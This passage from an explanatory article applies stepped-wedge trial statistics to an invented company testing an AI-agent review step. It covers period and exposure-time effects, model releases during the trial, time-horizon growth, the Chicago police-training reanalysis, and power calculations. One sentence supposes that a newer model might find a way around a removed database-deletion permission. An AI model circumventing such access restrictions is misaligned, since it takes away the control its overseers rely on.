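|---|---|
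| $\mu$, overall level | Nothing beyond a common starting point |
| $\beta_j$, period effect | Every team shares the same change from a reference quarter |
| $\theta X_{ij}$, practice effect | The effect is immediate, lasting and the same for every team in every quarter |
| $\alpha_i$, team effect | A team's usual difference from the others never changes, and such differences follow a normal distribution |
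| $e_{ij}$, residual | It is independent from one quarter to the next, with the same variance throughout |

In the example with rising incidents, $\mu$ is 4, the period effects are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and $\theta$ is −1. Suppose a team that usually has two more incidents than average adopted the step in quarter 3. Its predicted count for quarter 4 is 4 + 3 − 1 + 2 = 8 incidents. If the team records 9, the residual is 1.

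Most of the adjustment for changing incident rates comes from the period effects. The statistical model estimates a separate effect for each quarter, so it doesn't assume a straight-line trend and can adjust for a sudden drop after a new AI model is released as easily as for a slow decline. Nobody needs to know the cause of a change, as long as it affects every team alike.

The assumptions about variance are less realistic for incidents, since a team with 8 incidents a quarter will usually vary more than a team with 2. Analysts can use a version of the model for counts, in which the terms add up to the logarithm of the incident rate. Then $\theta$ gives a percentage reduction, and "the same change" for every team means the same percentage change. The choice of version matters when the background rate is changing. A safety practice that always prevents 25% of incidents prevents one when a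 team would have had 4 and two when it would have had 8. If the background rate rises during the trial, the effect therefore grows when measured in incidents but stays the same as a percentage.

### A new model in only some of the teams

A company running a trial for more than a year should expect several new models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks how well AI agents perform on tasks of different lengths, added five Anthropic models between August 2025 and May 2026. If all 12 invented teams switch to a new model on the same day, the period effects account for any resulting change in incident rates. But teams may choose their own switching dates, or a new model may reach one product first, and the period effects would then not fully account for the change.

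Suppose that in quarter 3, waiting teams would average 4 incidents and teams with the step would average 3, but a new model reaches three of the six waiting teams and prevents two incidents in each. The waiting teams' average drops to 3, and the step appears to do nothing. If the new model had gone to three teams with the step, the step would have appeared to prevent two incidents per team instead of one. A period effect can't correct this, because the new model doesn't affect all the teams in the quarter.

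How serious this is depends on why those teams got the new model. If the decision had nothing to do with the order of adoption, the two errors are equally likely, and the problem is extra noise. If managers give the new model first to teams with the review step because those teams seem safer, the error is in the same direction each time, and adding more teams won't fix it.

For the noise, analysts can add a team-by-period term, $v_{ij}$, which lets each team depart from the common trend by a different random amount each quarter. With data on individual agent sessions, numbered $l$, the model becomes

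$$Y_{ijl} = \mu + \beta_j + \theta X_{ij} + \alpha_i + v_{ij} + e_{ijl}$$

The extra term allows for two sessions from the same team being more alike if they also come from the same quarter. It mainly stops the analysis from treating thousands of sessions that share one disturbance as thousands of independent pieces of evidence. It doesn't remove the disturbance from the estimate. In the invented trial, if lasting team differences, chance and these disturbances each contribute equally to the variance of a team's quarterly count, the margin of error should be over a third wider than an analysis without the term would give. Even that may be too narrow, because the term treats each quarter's disturbance as new, while a team that gets a new model in quarter 3 usually still has it in quarter 4.

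A surge in use is easier to deal with if the company plans for it. For example, if the 12 teams work on three products, four teams to each, heavy use of one product might add three incidents to each of its teams in quarter 4. If a simple draw decides the order in which teams adopt the step, there is about a 24% chance that at least two of the three teams still waiting that quarter work on this product. If exactly two do, the surge raises the waiting teams' average by 2 and the other teams' average by only 0.67, which makes the step look better by 1.33 incidents per team.

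The company can prevent this by drawing lots separately within each product, so that every sequence gets one team from each. The surge then raises both averages by one. This still leaves 13,824 possible orders, which is plenty. Hussey and Hughes suggest giving groups of clusters with similar expected trends their own period effects. The midwifery trial, which had five teams at each of two hospitals, could be analysed this way. But with only four teams per product, each set of period effects would be estimated from very little data.

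The easiest precaution is to record which model each team uses, so that analysts can add a term for model version or compare only teams on the same version. In the quarter 3 example, the three waiting teams still on the old model average 4 incidents and the six teams with the step average 3, so comparing these groups gives the correct effect. Teams often run several models at once, so the company should record the share of sessions on each model and the date of every switch.

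If every team gets the new model on the day it adopts the review step, no analysis can separate the effects of the two changes, however good the records are. Adjusting for the model may also be wrong if the company allows a team to use a more powerful one *because* it has the review step. The model change is then a consequence of the practice, and adjusting for it leaves out part of what the practice does. It would be simplest for the company to set the dates of model changes without regard to the adoption schedule.

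### When newer models fail differently

So far the step has prevented the same number of incidents whenever a team uses it. But a reviewer who easily spots an old model's mistyped command may miss a newer model's mistake if it is spread over 50 plausible actions. The step then becomes less effective over calendar time, for new and experienced adopters alike. This differs from an effect that changes with exposure time, as when reviewers improve with experience.

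Lee, Turner and Kenny (2024), in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary*, worked out what the constant-effect model estimates in this situation. It gives a weighted average of the effects in the different periods, with weights

$$w_j = \frac{6(j-1)(Q+1-j)}{Q(Q+1)(Q-1)}$$

The factor $j-1$ is the number of sequences that have the practice in period $j$, and $Q+1-j$ is the number still waiting. Periods in which the two groups are closest in size therefore get the most weight. The last period gets zero weight, because no cluster without the practice is left for comparison. No weight is negative, so if the practice never does harm, the model can't make it look harmful.

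The exposure-time model, which estimates a separate effect for each length of time since adoption, is less reliable here. The table applies both models to a review step that prevents three incidents per team in quarter 2, one in quarter 3 and none in quarter 4. The weights for the exposure-time model assume that lasting differences between teams account for half the variance in teams' quarterly counts.

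| | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Average prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents prevented per team | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Weights in the constant-effect model | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| Weights in the exposure-time model | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.84 |

The constant-effect model is nearly right, while the exposure-time model misses more than a third of the benefit. The exposure-time model still gets the direction right with only four sequences, but in larger trials some of its weights can be negative, which can give its estimate the wrong sign. Lee and colleagues simulated a trial with 18 clusters and 10 periods, in which the effect was 6 in the second period and faded to zero by the seventh, without ever being negative. The true average over the periods that could be estimated was 1.325, but the exposure-time model's average estimate was below zero.

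In the same simulation, their formula gives an expected estimate of 1.0 for the constant-effect model, which is much closer to the true average. But the model's 95% confidence intervals were so narrow that they almost never contained that average. The exposure-time model's intervals nearly always contained it because they were so wide. A company that relied on the constant-effect model would get roughly the right estimate but be far too confident in it.

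The constant-effect model can get the direction wrong when a practice helps in some periods and harms in others. For example, if the invented step prevented two incidents per team in each of quarters 2 and 4 but caused 3.5 in quarter 3, its true average effect would be a small benefit, but the model would estimate a small harm. Lee and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice.

A model that instead estimates a separate effect for each calendar period works if the effect depends only on calendar time. If the effect depends on exposure time, this model can also reverse the sign of the estimate. In these simulations, ignoring the correlation between a cluster's results in different periods reduced the errors from choosing the wrong model, but usually made the estimates considerably less precise.

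Analysts may not be able to tell from the data which model is right. When Lee and colleagues reanalysed a trial that removed weekend health services from 12 Australian hospital wards, the constant-effect estimate was close to the calendar-time average and well below the exposure-time average. The calendar-time model scored much better on the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure of fit, with about 37,000 against 43,000 for the others (lower is better). But that model can't estimate an effect in the last of the seven periods, and its score is about 14% lower, as expected if the analysis had left that period out. Scores based on different amounts of data aren't comparable, so the difference is probably weak evidence about which model is right. Lee and colleagues recommend choosing the model in advance, based on what is known about the practice, which seems wise.

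### Ten times the time horizon in a year

How much could models change during a trial? METR measures an AI agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the agent is predicted to complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year:

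$$2^{12/3.6} \approx 10$$

If the invented company always uses the latest models, its team-quarters with the review step come an average of six months later than those without it, and by then the models' time horizon is about three times as long.

The growth rate seems fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do METR's tasks and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. If the 3.6-month doubling time is equally robust, time horizons grow about eightfold to thirteenfold in a year. The time horizons themselves are less certain, but an error that multiplies them all by the same factor doesn't affect their growth rate.

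A tenfold increase in time horizon is harder to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Equal multiples therefore don't always mean equal gains in ability, although the discrepancy was mainly among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, and leading models now have much longer time horizons. METR also cautions that its tasks are mostly in software and are "cleaner" than real work. Time horizons also don't measure safety. As they lengthen, incidents could fall because models make fewer mistakes, or rise because people trust them with longer and riskier jobs.

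Still, this much change makes it doubtful that a trial's result will apply by the time the company can use it. The constant-effect estimate centres on the middle of quarter 3. If the company waits six months after the trial for late incidents to surface, it will get the result 13.5 months after that midpoint, when time horizons may be 13 times as long. The effect of a practice can also depend heavily on the model. In the experiments on teams of AI agents, naming a safety lead helped greatly with one model and not at all with another.

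A trial of this size also cannot show whether the effect is fading. If the step prevents one incident per team, the difference between the quarter 2 and quarter 4 estimates has a margin of error of about 3.5 incidents from chance variation alone. Rolling the step out monthly instead of quarterly would finish the trial in five months. Time horizons would grow about 2.6-fold in that time instead of 18-fold, but there would be only a third as many incidents to analyse. Keeping every team on one model would remove the disturbance entirely, but the trial would then test the step on a model that the company may be about to retire.

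Some results should last longer than others. Removing an agent's permission to delete a live database works even if nobody recognises the agent's mistakes, so it should keep working when the model changes, unless the new model finds a way around the restriction. A review step depends on people noticing what is wrong with a request, which may get harder as models improve. For practices like this, the company could keep a small experiment going after the rollout by letting a random 5% of low-risk requests through without review, so that it can compare reviewed and unreviewed low-risk requests for each new model.

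## Effects that grow or fade after adoption

A practice can also become more or less effective the longer a team has had it, even when models and workload stay the same. This is change over exposure time, which is counted from the day each team adopts the practice. Reviewers may need months to learn which requests are dangerous, much as surgeons improve with a new operation. A monitoring tool may help most in the first quarter, before engineers tire of false alarms and stop opening the alerts. Staff forget what a course taught them, and a course taught in monthly modules can't have its full effect until people have finished it.

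The constant-effect model assumes that a practice's effect doesn't grow or fade after adoption. When that assumption is wrong, the model's estimate often isn't any sort of average of the good and bad quarters, and in the invented trial it can make a useful review step look harmful.

### Experienced teams as controls

Suppose the review step prevents nothing in a team's first quarter with it, one incident in the second, two in the third and three in the fourth. There is no background trend, and a team without the step has 4 incidents a quarter. Bold figures are for teams with the step:

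| Incidents per team | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence 1 | 4 | **4** | **3** | **2** | **1** |
| Sequence 2 | 4 | 4 | **4** | **3** | **2** |
| Sequence 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** | **3** |
| Sequence 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** |

The step never does any harm, and over four quarters of exposure it prevents an average of 1.5 incidents per quarter.

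The trouble starts when sequence 4 adopts the step in quarter 5, because no team is still waiting. The model has to work out how much incidents would have changed between quarters 4 and 5 anyway, and only the first three sequences can help. They had the step in both quarters. If its effect is constant, it can't explain why each of them had one incident fewer in quarter 5, so the model attributes the drop to a background trend. Sequence 4 should then have dropped by one as well, but it stayed at 4. Compared with sequence 1, it appears to have gained an incident by adopting the step:

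$$(4 - 4) - (1 - 2) = +1$$

New adopters look worse by comparison when experienced teams improve faster. In quarters 2 to 4, the model also makes sound comparisons with teams still waiting to adopt, so its overall estimate combines sound comparisons with misleading ones.

### How the model weights each quarter of exposure

Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, worked out the mixture exactly. They considered a trial with $Q$ equal sequences and $Q+1$ equally spaced periods, in which the practice has effect $\delta(s)$ in a cluster's $s$-th period of exposure. If an analyst fits the constant-effect model, the expected estimate is a weighted sum of these effects:

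$$E[\hat\theta] = \sum_{s=1}^{Q} w(Q,\phi,s)\,\delta(s)$$

$$w(Q,\phi,s) = \frac{6(s-Q-1)\big[(1+2\phi Q)s-(1+\phi+\phi Q)Q\big]}{Q(Q+1)(\phi Q^2+2Q-\phi Q-2)}$$

As in the formula for anticipation, $\phi$ is the correlation between a cluster's average results in different periods:

$$\phi = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the lasting differences between clusters, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of single observations within a cluster, and $n$ is the number of observations per cluster in each period. The weights sum to one, so the model gives the right answer when the effect is constant. They don't depend on the background trend. Some of them can be negative, and the weight on the longest exposure is always negative if $\phi$ is above zero.

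The invented trial has four sequences. If $\phi = 0.5$, lasting differences between teams account for half the variance in their quarterly counts. With about 4 incidents a quarter, chance alone gives a variance of about 4, so this means that the teams' underlying rates have a standard deviation of about 2. The formula then reduces to $(s-5)(5s-14)/40$. The table applies the resulting weights to the review step and to a course that works well at first but that staff gradually forget:

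| | 1st quarter of exposure | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | True average | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.05 | −0.15 | | |
| Review step: change in incidents | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −1.5 | +0.25 |
| Course: change in incidents | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1.5 | −3.25 |

The review step appears to add 0.25 incidents per team per quarter, and the course appears to prevent 3.25, more than it prevents even in its best quarter. A company that relied on these estimates would keep the course and drop the review step, although both prevented the same number of incidents on average. By the fourth quarter of exposure, the review step was preventing three incidents per team, while the course was no longer preventing any.

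The negative weights come from quarter 5, when the model gives sequences 1 and 2 weights of −0.15 and −0.05, and sequences 3 and 4 weights of 0.05 and 0.15. The teams that have had the step longest therefore serve as the control group for those that have just adopted it.

The problem gets worse as $\phi$ rises, and $\phi$ rises with more data on each cluster. Kenny and colleagues give an example in which two observations from the same cluster have a correlation of only 0.05. With 10 observations per cluster in each period, $\phi$ is 0.34, and with 50 it is 0.72. If the invented company measured something common, such as failures on planted tests, $\phi$ might be close to 1. The weights would then be about 1.0, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, and a step with the same pattern of effects would appear to add half a failure instead of a quarter.

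An analyst can avoid negative weights by ignoring the correlation, which means setting $\phi$ to zero. The weights become 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The estimate in the example then has the right sign, but the review step appears to prevent only half an incident, which is a third of the true average.

Kenny and colleagues found signs of the same problem in two real trials. In the Australian trial, the constant-effect model estimated that removing weekend services lengthened patients' stays by about 12%. A model with a separate effect for each length of exposure put the average increase at about 26%. The constant-effect estimate was lower than the estimated effect at every exposure time, so it wasn't an ordinary average of them.

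The other was Washington state's trial of treating patients' sexual partners. The constant-effect model gave an odds ratio for infection of 0.95 (95% interval 0.86 to 1.04), a slight benefit, and the more flexible model gave 1.17 (0.93 to 1.46), a slight harm. Neither result was statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that the scheme was harmful, but it shows that the choice of model can change the direction of an estimate.

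### A separate effect for each quarter of exposure

The exposure-time model replaces the single effect $\theta$ with one effect for each length of exposure:

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + \beta_j + \delta_{s_{ij}}X_{ij} + \alpha_i + e_{ij}$$

The subscript $s_{ij}$ is the number of quarters team $i$ has had the practice by quarter $j$, including quarter $j$. In the invented trial, the model's estimates of $\delta_1$, $\delta_2$, $\delta_3$ and $\delta_4$ on average equal the true values of 0, −1, −2 and −3.

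A company will usually want a single number as well. The time-averaged effect is the mean over a stated range of exposure times. From $s_1$ to $s_2$ it is

$$\Psi_{[s_1,s_2]} = \frac{1}{s_2-s_1}\int_{s_1}^{s_2}\delta(s)\,ds$$

With quarterly data, the time-averaged effect is the average of the quarterly effects. For the review step it is −1.5 over the first four quarters of exposure, or −2 if the company leaves out the first quarter as a settling-in period. Both figures are correct, so a time-averaged effect means little unless the period it covers is stated. Two trials of the same practice can also produce different averages only because one ran longer.

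The long-term effect is the level at which the practice's effect settles. A trial can estimate it only if the effect has stopped changing by the end. In the example, the effect is still growing by one incident a quarter when the trial ends, so −3 is the effect after a year, not the long-term effect.

Only sequence 1 reaches a fourth quarter of exposure, and it does so in quarter 5, when there are no waiting teams to compare it with. The model therefore estimates $\delta_4$ through a chain of comparisons, as Halkiewicz and Alexeev (2026) explain in *Adequacy radii for stepped-wedge trials with time-varying effects*. In quarter 5, sequence 1 has three fewer incidents than sequence 4, after allowing for any lasting difference between them. This is the gap between the effects of a fourth and a first quarter of exposure. Comparisons with waiting teams in earlier quarters show that the effect of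 a first quarter is zero, so the effect of a fourth must be −3.

The chain is valid only if the step helps a team that adopts it in quarter 5 as much as it helped one that adopted it in quarter 2. This assumption fails if newer models have made mistakes harder for reviewers to spot. The estimate also depends heavily on the three teams that adopted first. If their reviewers are unusually good, the trial doesn't show how much an ordinary team would improve in a year.

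Kenny and colleagues compared the models in simulated trials with 24 clusters and seven periods. When the effect varied with exposure, the constant-effect model was badly biased and its confidence intervals missed the true value far too often. When the effect was delayed, it was also much less likely to detect that the practice worked. The exposure-time model's estimates were right on average for every pattern they tried but were less precise, so a trial that uses this model usually needs more teams.

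One compromise between the two is to estimate one effect for the first quarter and another for all later ones, if the company knows that reviewers finish learning within two quarters. This makes the long-term effect much easier to estimate, but the result will be biased if learning continues. Another is to assume that the effect only grows or only fades. Kenny and colleagues tried a Bayesian version of this, which combines the data with assumptions about when most of the change happens. For the Washington trial, changing those assumptions moved the average odds ratio from 1.01 to 1.17, so they recommend the method only for exploration.

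They advise using the constant-effect model for a trial's main result only when there is good reason to expect an immediate and lasting effect, and checking it against a more flexible model even then. They give a surgical checklist as an example of a practice that should work immediately. That may be optimistic, because deaths fell only gradually in the veterans' hospitals that Gawande cited. Removing an agent's permission to delete a database is a better example, because nobody has to learn anything for it to work.

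Halkiewicz and Alexeev also explained why the calendar-time model had scored so well when Lee and colleagues reanalysed the Australian trial. They reproduced the model's score exactly by leaving out the last period, which had 2,064 admissions. When they fitted all the models to the same data, its advantage shrank from about 6,000 points to between 8 and 18, which is weak evidence with only 12 wards.

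### What economists do with staggered adoption

Economists had the same problem when they studied laws and programmes that reach different places at different times. Their standard method, two-way fixed effects, is the constant-effect model with a separate fixed term for each cluster. In 2021 Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that its estimate is a weighted average of many comparisons, each between two groups over two stretches of time. Some of these compare new adopters with groups that already have the treatment, as happened to sequence 4. His result explains the problem but doesn't provide a replacement for the method.

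In the same year, Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published a method that leaves those comparisons out. For each group of adopters $g$ in each period $t$, it takes the change since the period just before adoption and subtracts the change among clusters still waiting:

$$\hat\tau_{g,t} = (\bar Y_{g,t}-\bar Y_{g,g-1}) - (\bar Y_{\text{waiting},t}-\bar Y_{\text{waiting},g-1})$$

Here $g$ is the period in which the group adopts. For sequence 1 in quarter 4, this gives (2 − 4) − (4 − 4) = −2, which is the correct effect for a third quarter of exposure. The method needs parallel trends but not a random order, so the invented company could use it even if managers had chosen who went first. It can't estimate anything for quarter 5, because no team is still waiting to adopt by then. It can therefore estimate the effects of the first three quarters of exposure, which average −1, but not the fourth.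 It also tends to be imprecise, partly because it uses a single quarter as each group's baseline.

Roth and Sant'Anna showed that a random order allows a more precise estimate. In the simplest case, with one group adopting in period 2 and another still waiting, they consider estimates of the form

$$\hat\theta_\beta = (\bar Y_{\text{adopters},2}-\bar Y_{\text{waiting},2}) - \beta\,(\bar Y_{\text{adopters},1}-\bar Y_{\text{waiting},1})$$

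Difference-in-differences sets $\beta$ to 1, which subtracts the full earlier gap between the groups, while a plain comparison in period 2 sets $\beta$ to 0, which ignores that gap. Suppose the adopters average 5 incidents in quarter 1 and 4 in quarter 2, while the waiting teams average 4 in both. Difference-in-differences then gives an estimate of one incident prevented by the step, and the plain comparison gives an estimate of zero.

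If the company drew lots, the gap in quarter 1 was due to chance, and both methods are right on average. The most precise choice of $\beta$ depends on how much of a gap like this usually persists. With $\phi = 0.5$, about half of it persists, so the best $\beta$ is 0.5 and the estimate is half an incident prevented. Roth and Sant'Anna extend this idea to rollouts with many adoption dates and estimate the best $\beta$ from the data.

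Roth and Sant'Anna's method is a poor choice if the rollout order wasn't random. When volunteers go first, their lower incident rate is a lasting difference, and subtracting only half of it leaves the rest in the estimate. The method also needs many clusters, because its guarantees are for large groups and three teams per sequence are too few to estimate how a team's results in one quarter relate to its results in the next. A small company could still use the permutation test they recommend, which recalculates the result under many reshuffled rollout orders. If the step has no effect on any team, this test gives false alarms at no more than the stated rate, even with 12 teams.

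All the methods in the table also assume that teams don't react before they adopt:

| Method | Main assumption | Estimate for the review step | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-effect model | The effect never changes | +0.25 | Can get the direction wrong |
| Exposure-time model | The effect depends only on exposure time | −1.5 over four quarters of exposure | Less precise |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | Parallel trends | −1 over three quarters of exposure | No estimate for quarter 5, and often imprecise |
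| Roth and Sant'Anna | Random timing | −1 over three quarters of exposure | No estimate for quarter 5, and needs many clusters |

### How much change the simple model tolerates

The review step's effect in the example changes a great deal, from preventing no incidents to preventing three a quarter. To test whether the constant-effect model is good enough for milder changes, Halkiewicz and Alexeev calculated how much an effect can vary before the model's 95% confidence interval contains the true time-averaged effect less than 90% of the time. They measured variation as the root-mean-square distance of the effects from their average, divided by the effect that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting.

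The answer is about 12% for two-way fixed effects, in any trial with equal sequences and at least four periods. For the invented trial with $\phi = 0.5$, their formula gives 14%. Suppose the company planned its trial to detect one incident prevented per quarter, and the true benefit grows steadily from 0.8 incidents in the first quarter of exposure to 1.2 in the fourth. That growth is enough to reduce the interval's coverage to 90%. The expected estimate is 0.77, which is below the true benefit in every quarter.

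Larger changes in the effect make the interval much less reliable. Halkiewicz and Alexeev considered a trial with 24 clusters and five periods in which the effect rises from half the planned size to one and a half times that size. The interval then contains the true average only 59% of the time. They estimated that the effect in the Australian trial varied about five times as much as the model could tolerate. If the estimated effects were the true ones, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true average in 3% of such trials.

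Adding more teams to each sequence doesn't remove the bias. It narrows the intervals but leaves them centred on the same wrong value, so even smaller variations in the effect after adoption can make the intervals miss the true value.

The company also can't rely on a statistical test to determine whether the effect is constant. Halkiewicz and Alexeev examined a trial of digital support for tuberculosis patients at 18 health facilities and detected no variation with exposure. But the test had only a 37% chance of detecting the most damaging pattern of variation at three times the tolerable level, even though variation that large would have halved the interval's coverage. A company that waits for a significant result before abandoning the constant-effect model will often keep the model when it shouldn't.

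Adding a quarter of records from before the rollout raised the tolerable variation from 13% to 15% in the five-period example, while adding a quarter after everyone had adopted the practice lowered it to 12%. Keeping some clusters without the practice until measurement ends works better because it provides a control group in every period. Holding back four of 24 clusters raised the tolerable variation to 17% and made the exposure-time model considerably more precise.

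Suppose four teams in the invented company don't get the review step until after quarter 5, and the other eight adopt in pairs. The constant-effect weights become 0.64, 0.30, 0.08 and −0.02, and the expected estimate changes from +0.25 to −0.4, which has the right sign but is still far from −1.5. In a parallel trial, where half the teams adopt in quarter 2 and the rest wait until the end, every quarter of exposure gets the same weight and the model's estimate is right on average. The parallel trial therefore handles learning and forgetting best, but it also puts the heaviest load on the company's trainers in a single quarter.

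### Several practices at once

Companies seldom introduce one practice at a time. *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that when the effect of one practice changes over time, it can distort the estimated effect of another.

They give an example with three periods and two practices. Two of the four sequences adopt one practice each in period 3. The other two start with different practices in period 2, and each adds the remaining practice in period 3. If the figures are incidents prevented, practice A prevents one in its first period and causes one in its second, so its average effect is zero. Practice B prevents two and then three, an average of 2.5. With plenty of data on each cluster, the constant-effect model's expected estimates are 1.125 for A and 1.375 for B, so A looks almost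 as effective as B even though it achieves nothing on average.

The estimate for a practice can be wrong in this way even if the practice's own effect is constant. The company might correctly believe that removing a permission works immediately and permanently, but still misjudge how much it helps because the reviewers introduced during the same trial were improving.

When one practice follows another, the delayed effect of the first can also be mistaken for an effect of the second. Suppose every team in the invented company gets a monitoring tool exactly one quarter after the review step. Reviewers start preventing incidents in their second quarter, when the tool arrives, so even a useless tool would seem to have caused the improvement. No analysis can separate the two effects without further assumptions, because every team's second quarter with the review step is also its first quarter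 with the tool.

The remedy is to have some teams start with the monitoring tool and others with the review step. Chen and colleagues show that this design can separate the effects of the two practices as they change over time, provided that neither practice alters the other's effect. That condition could easily fail here, because reviewers who see the tool's alerts may make better decisions.

### Chicago

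Chicago police officers took a course in procedural justice on randomised dates. The course taught them to show respect, neutrality and transparency. George Wood, Tom Tyler and Andrew Papachristos published the original study in 2020. The Law Society of Ireland's *Procedural justice training reduces police-public conflict in Chicago* (2020) reported the study's finding that the training had reduced complaints against officers by 10% and use of force by 6.4% over two years. According to Roth and Sant'Anna, these findings influenced policy debates about policing.

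Roth and Sant'Anna later found that the original analysis had not adjusted for the different sizes of the groups trained in different months. The data they later used had 47 groups, ranging from 3 officers to 575. Officers received an average of 0.052 complaints a month before the training, so the largest group would have about 30 complaints a month and the smallest about one every six months. This difference could mislead an analysis that compares totals, because a citywide fall of 10% would remove three complaints a month from the largest group and hardly any from the smallest, even if the course did nothing. This mistake is different from using experienced teams as controls, and neither Roth and Sant'Anna nor the published correction attributes the inflated results to negative weights.

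The original researchers wrote the correction, *Revised findings for "Procedural justice training reduces police use of force"* (Wood, Tyler and colleagues, 2021), with the two economists who had found the error. They called the error a subtle statistical problem and reanalysed the data with Callaway and Sant'Anna's method. They found no significant reduction in complaints or in sustained complaints (those that investigators upheld), and suggestive evidence of a reduction in use of force. The confidence intervals were wide enough to include both large effects and almost none.

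Roth and Sant'Anna later applied their own, more precise method to 5,537 officers over 72 months. The table gives the estimated change for each outcome as a percentage of its average in the year before the training began, with 95% intervals:

| Outcome | Callaway and Sant'Anna's method | Roth and Sant'Anna's method |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | −16% (−33% to 1%) | −5% (−13% to 4%) |
| Sustained complaints | 2% (−75% to 79%) | −15% (−33% to 2%) |
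| Use of force | −25% (−46% to −4%) | −18% (−32% to −3%) |

The earlier method could rule out only reductions in complaints above 33%, while the newer one rules out reductions above 13%. The original figure of 10% is still inside the interval, so the data don't refute it, but they are just as compatible with no reduction. The estimates for use of force are larger than the original 6.4%, which is strange for a correction of inflated results, but the percentages probably have different baselines.

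Even the estimated reduction in force depends on which officers are included. Officers could volunteer to train before their assigned date, and the data contain only the dates on which they actually trained, so an intention-to-treat analysis was impossible. Roth and Sant'Anna had already excluded the pilot programme and special units, which hadn't followed the random order. When they also left out officers trained in the final year, when volunteering was probably most common, the estimated reduction became smaller and was no longer statistically significant.

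Training in procedural justice may still work. *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of a more intensive course for officers at crime hot spots in several cities. The trained officers treated people more fairly and made fewer arrests, and crime also fell. As with the surgical checklist, practices with the same name can differ greatly in strength.

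The Chicago data also provide little information on whether the training's effects wore off. Roth and Sant'Anna estimated the effect in each of the first 24 months after an officer's course and found no clear effect on any outcome. Their overall averages depended somewhat on how they combined the months. For sustained complaints, an average that weighted calendar months equally showed a 17% reduction (p = 0.04), while one that weighted each training group by its number of officers showed a 13% reduction (p = 0.16). Roth and Sant'Anna reported both, but another analyst could have published only the significant result.

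Researchers have the same freedom whenever they don't fix the range of exposure times in advance. The research-methods blog Data Colada criticised the registered plan for another police-training trial because it let the researchers measure outcomes for "up to 12 months" and over unspecified shorter periods. They could have tried several periods and reported whichever gave the best result. The invented company can prevent this by deciding, before the first team adopts the review step, that its main result will be the average effect over the first four quarters of exposure.

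## How many teams a trial needs

An average over four quarters of exposure is sensible to measure, but 12 teams may be too few to measure it well. Power is the probability that a trial finds a statistically significant effect when the practice has an effect of a given size. Researchers usually want at least 80% power, and a trial's smallest detectable effect is the smallest effect it has an 80% chance of finding. At the usual 5% significance level, this is about 2.8 times the standard error, which is the typical distance between a trial's estimate and the true effect. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors from zero for 80% of estimates to reach that threshold.

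### The variance formula

Hussey and Hughes worked out the standard error for their constant-effect model. With $I$ clusters and $T$ periods, its square is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{I\sigma^2(\sigma^2+T\tau^2)}{(IU-W)\sigma^2+(U^2+ITU-TW-IV)\tau^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a team's quarterly count around its own usual level, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of those usual levels between teams. The other letters describe the schedule. $U$ is the number of team-quarters with the practice. To get $W$, we count the teams with the practice in each quarter, square each count and add the squares. To get $V$, we count the quarters with the practice for each team, square each count and add the squares.

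In the invented trial, $U$ is 30, $W$ is 0² + 3² + 6² + 9² + 12² = 270, and $V$ is 3 × (4² + 3² + 2² + 1²) = 90. As in the earlier examples, the variance from chance and the variance between teams are both about 4. Then

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{12\times4\times(4+5\times4)}{90\times4+270\times4}=\frac{1152}{1440}=0.8$$

The standard error is 0.89 incidents, so the step would have to prevent about 2.5 of every 4 incidents, or 63%, for the trial to have 80% power. Smaller effects need many more teams:

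| True fall in incidents | Power with 12 teams | Teams needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 92% | 12 |
| 50% | 61% | 20 |
| 25% | 20% | 76 |

The bottom row shows a step that prevents one incident per team per quarter, as in most of the examples so far. The trial would miss this effect four times out of five.

The formula somewhat underestimates the power to detect large effects, because counts vary less as incidents become rarer. A rough allowance for this lowers the 63% to about 54%. Forgetting the background trend when planning is a much worse mistake. If the company assumed that nothing else would change for five quarters, it would calculate that it could detect a fall of 40%. Baio, Copas and colleagues (2015), in *Sample size calculation for a stepped wedge trial*, warn that this omission grossly overstates power. They also cite a review of 38 stepped-wedge studies, eight of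 which reported no sample size calculation and ten of which used formulas meant for other designs.

The company can estimate both variances from its records before the rollout. *Emulating Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials to Evaluate Health Policies and Interventions* (2026) does this for lotteries meant to encourage Covid vaccination, basing its power calculation on data from weeks when American states had no lottery. The calculation assumes an effect a third as large as direct payments had achieved in an earlier trial, which is sensibly modest.

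### A tiny correlation that matters

Most papers on the subject describe differences between clusters by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in single observations that comes from differences between clusters:

$$\rho=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

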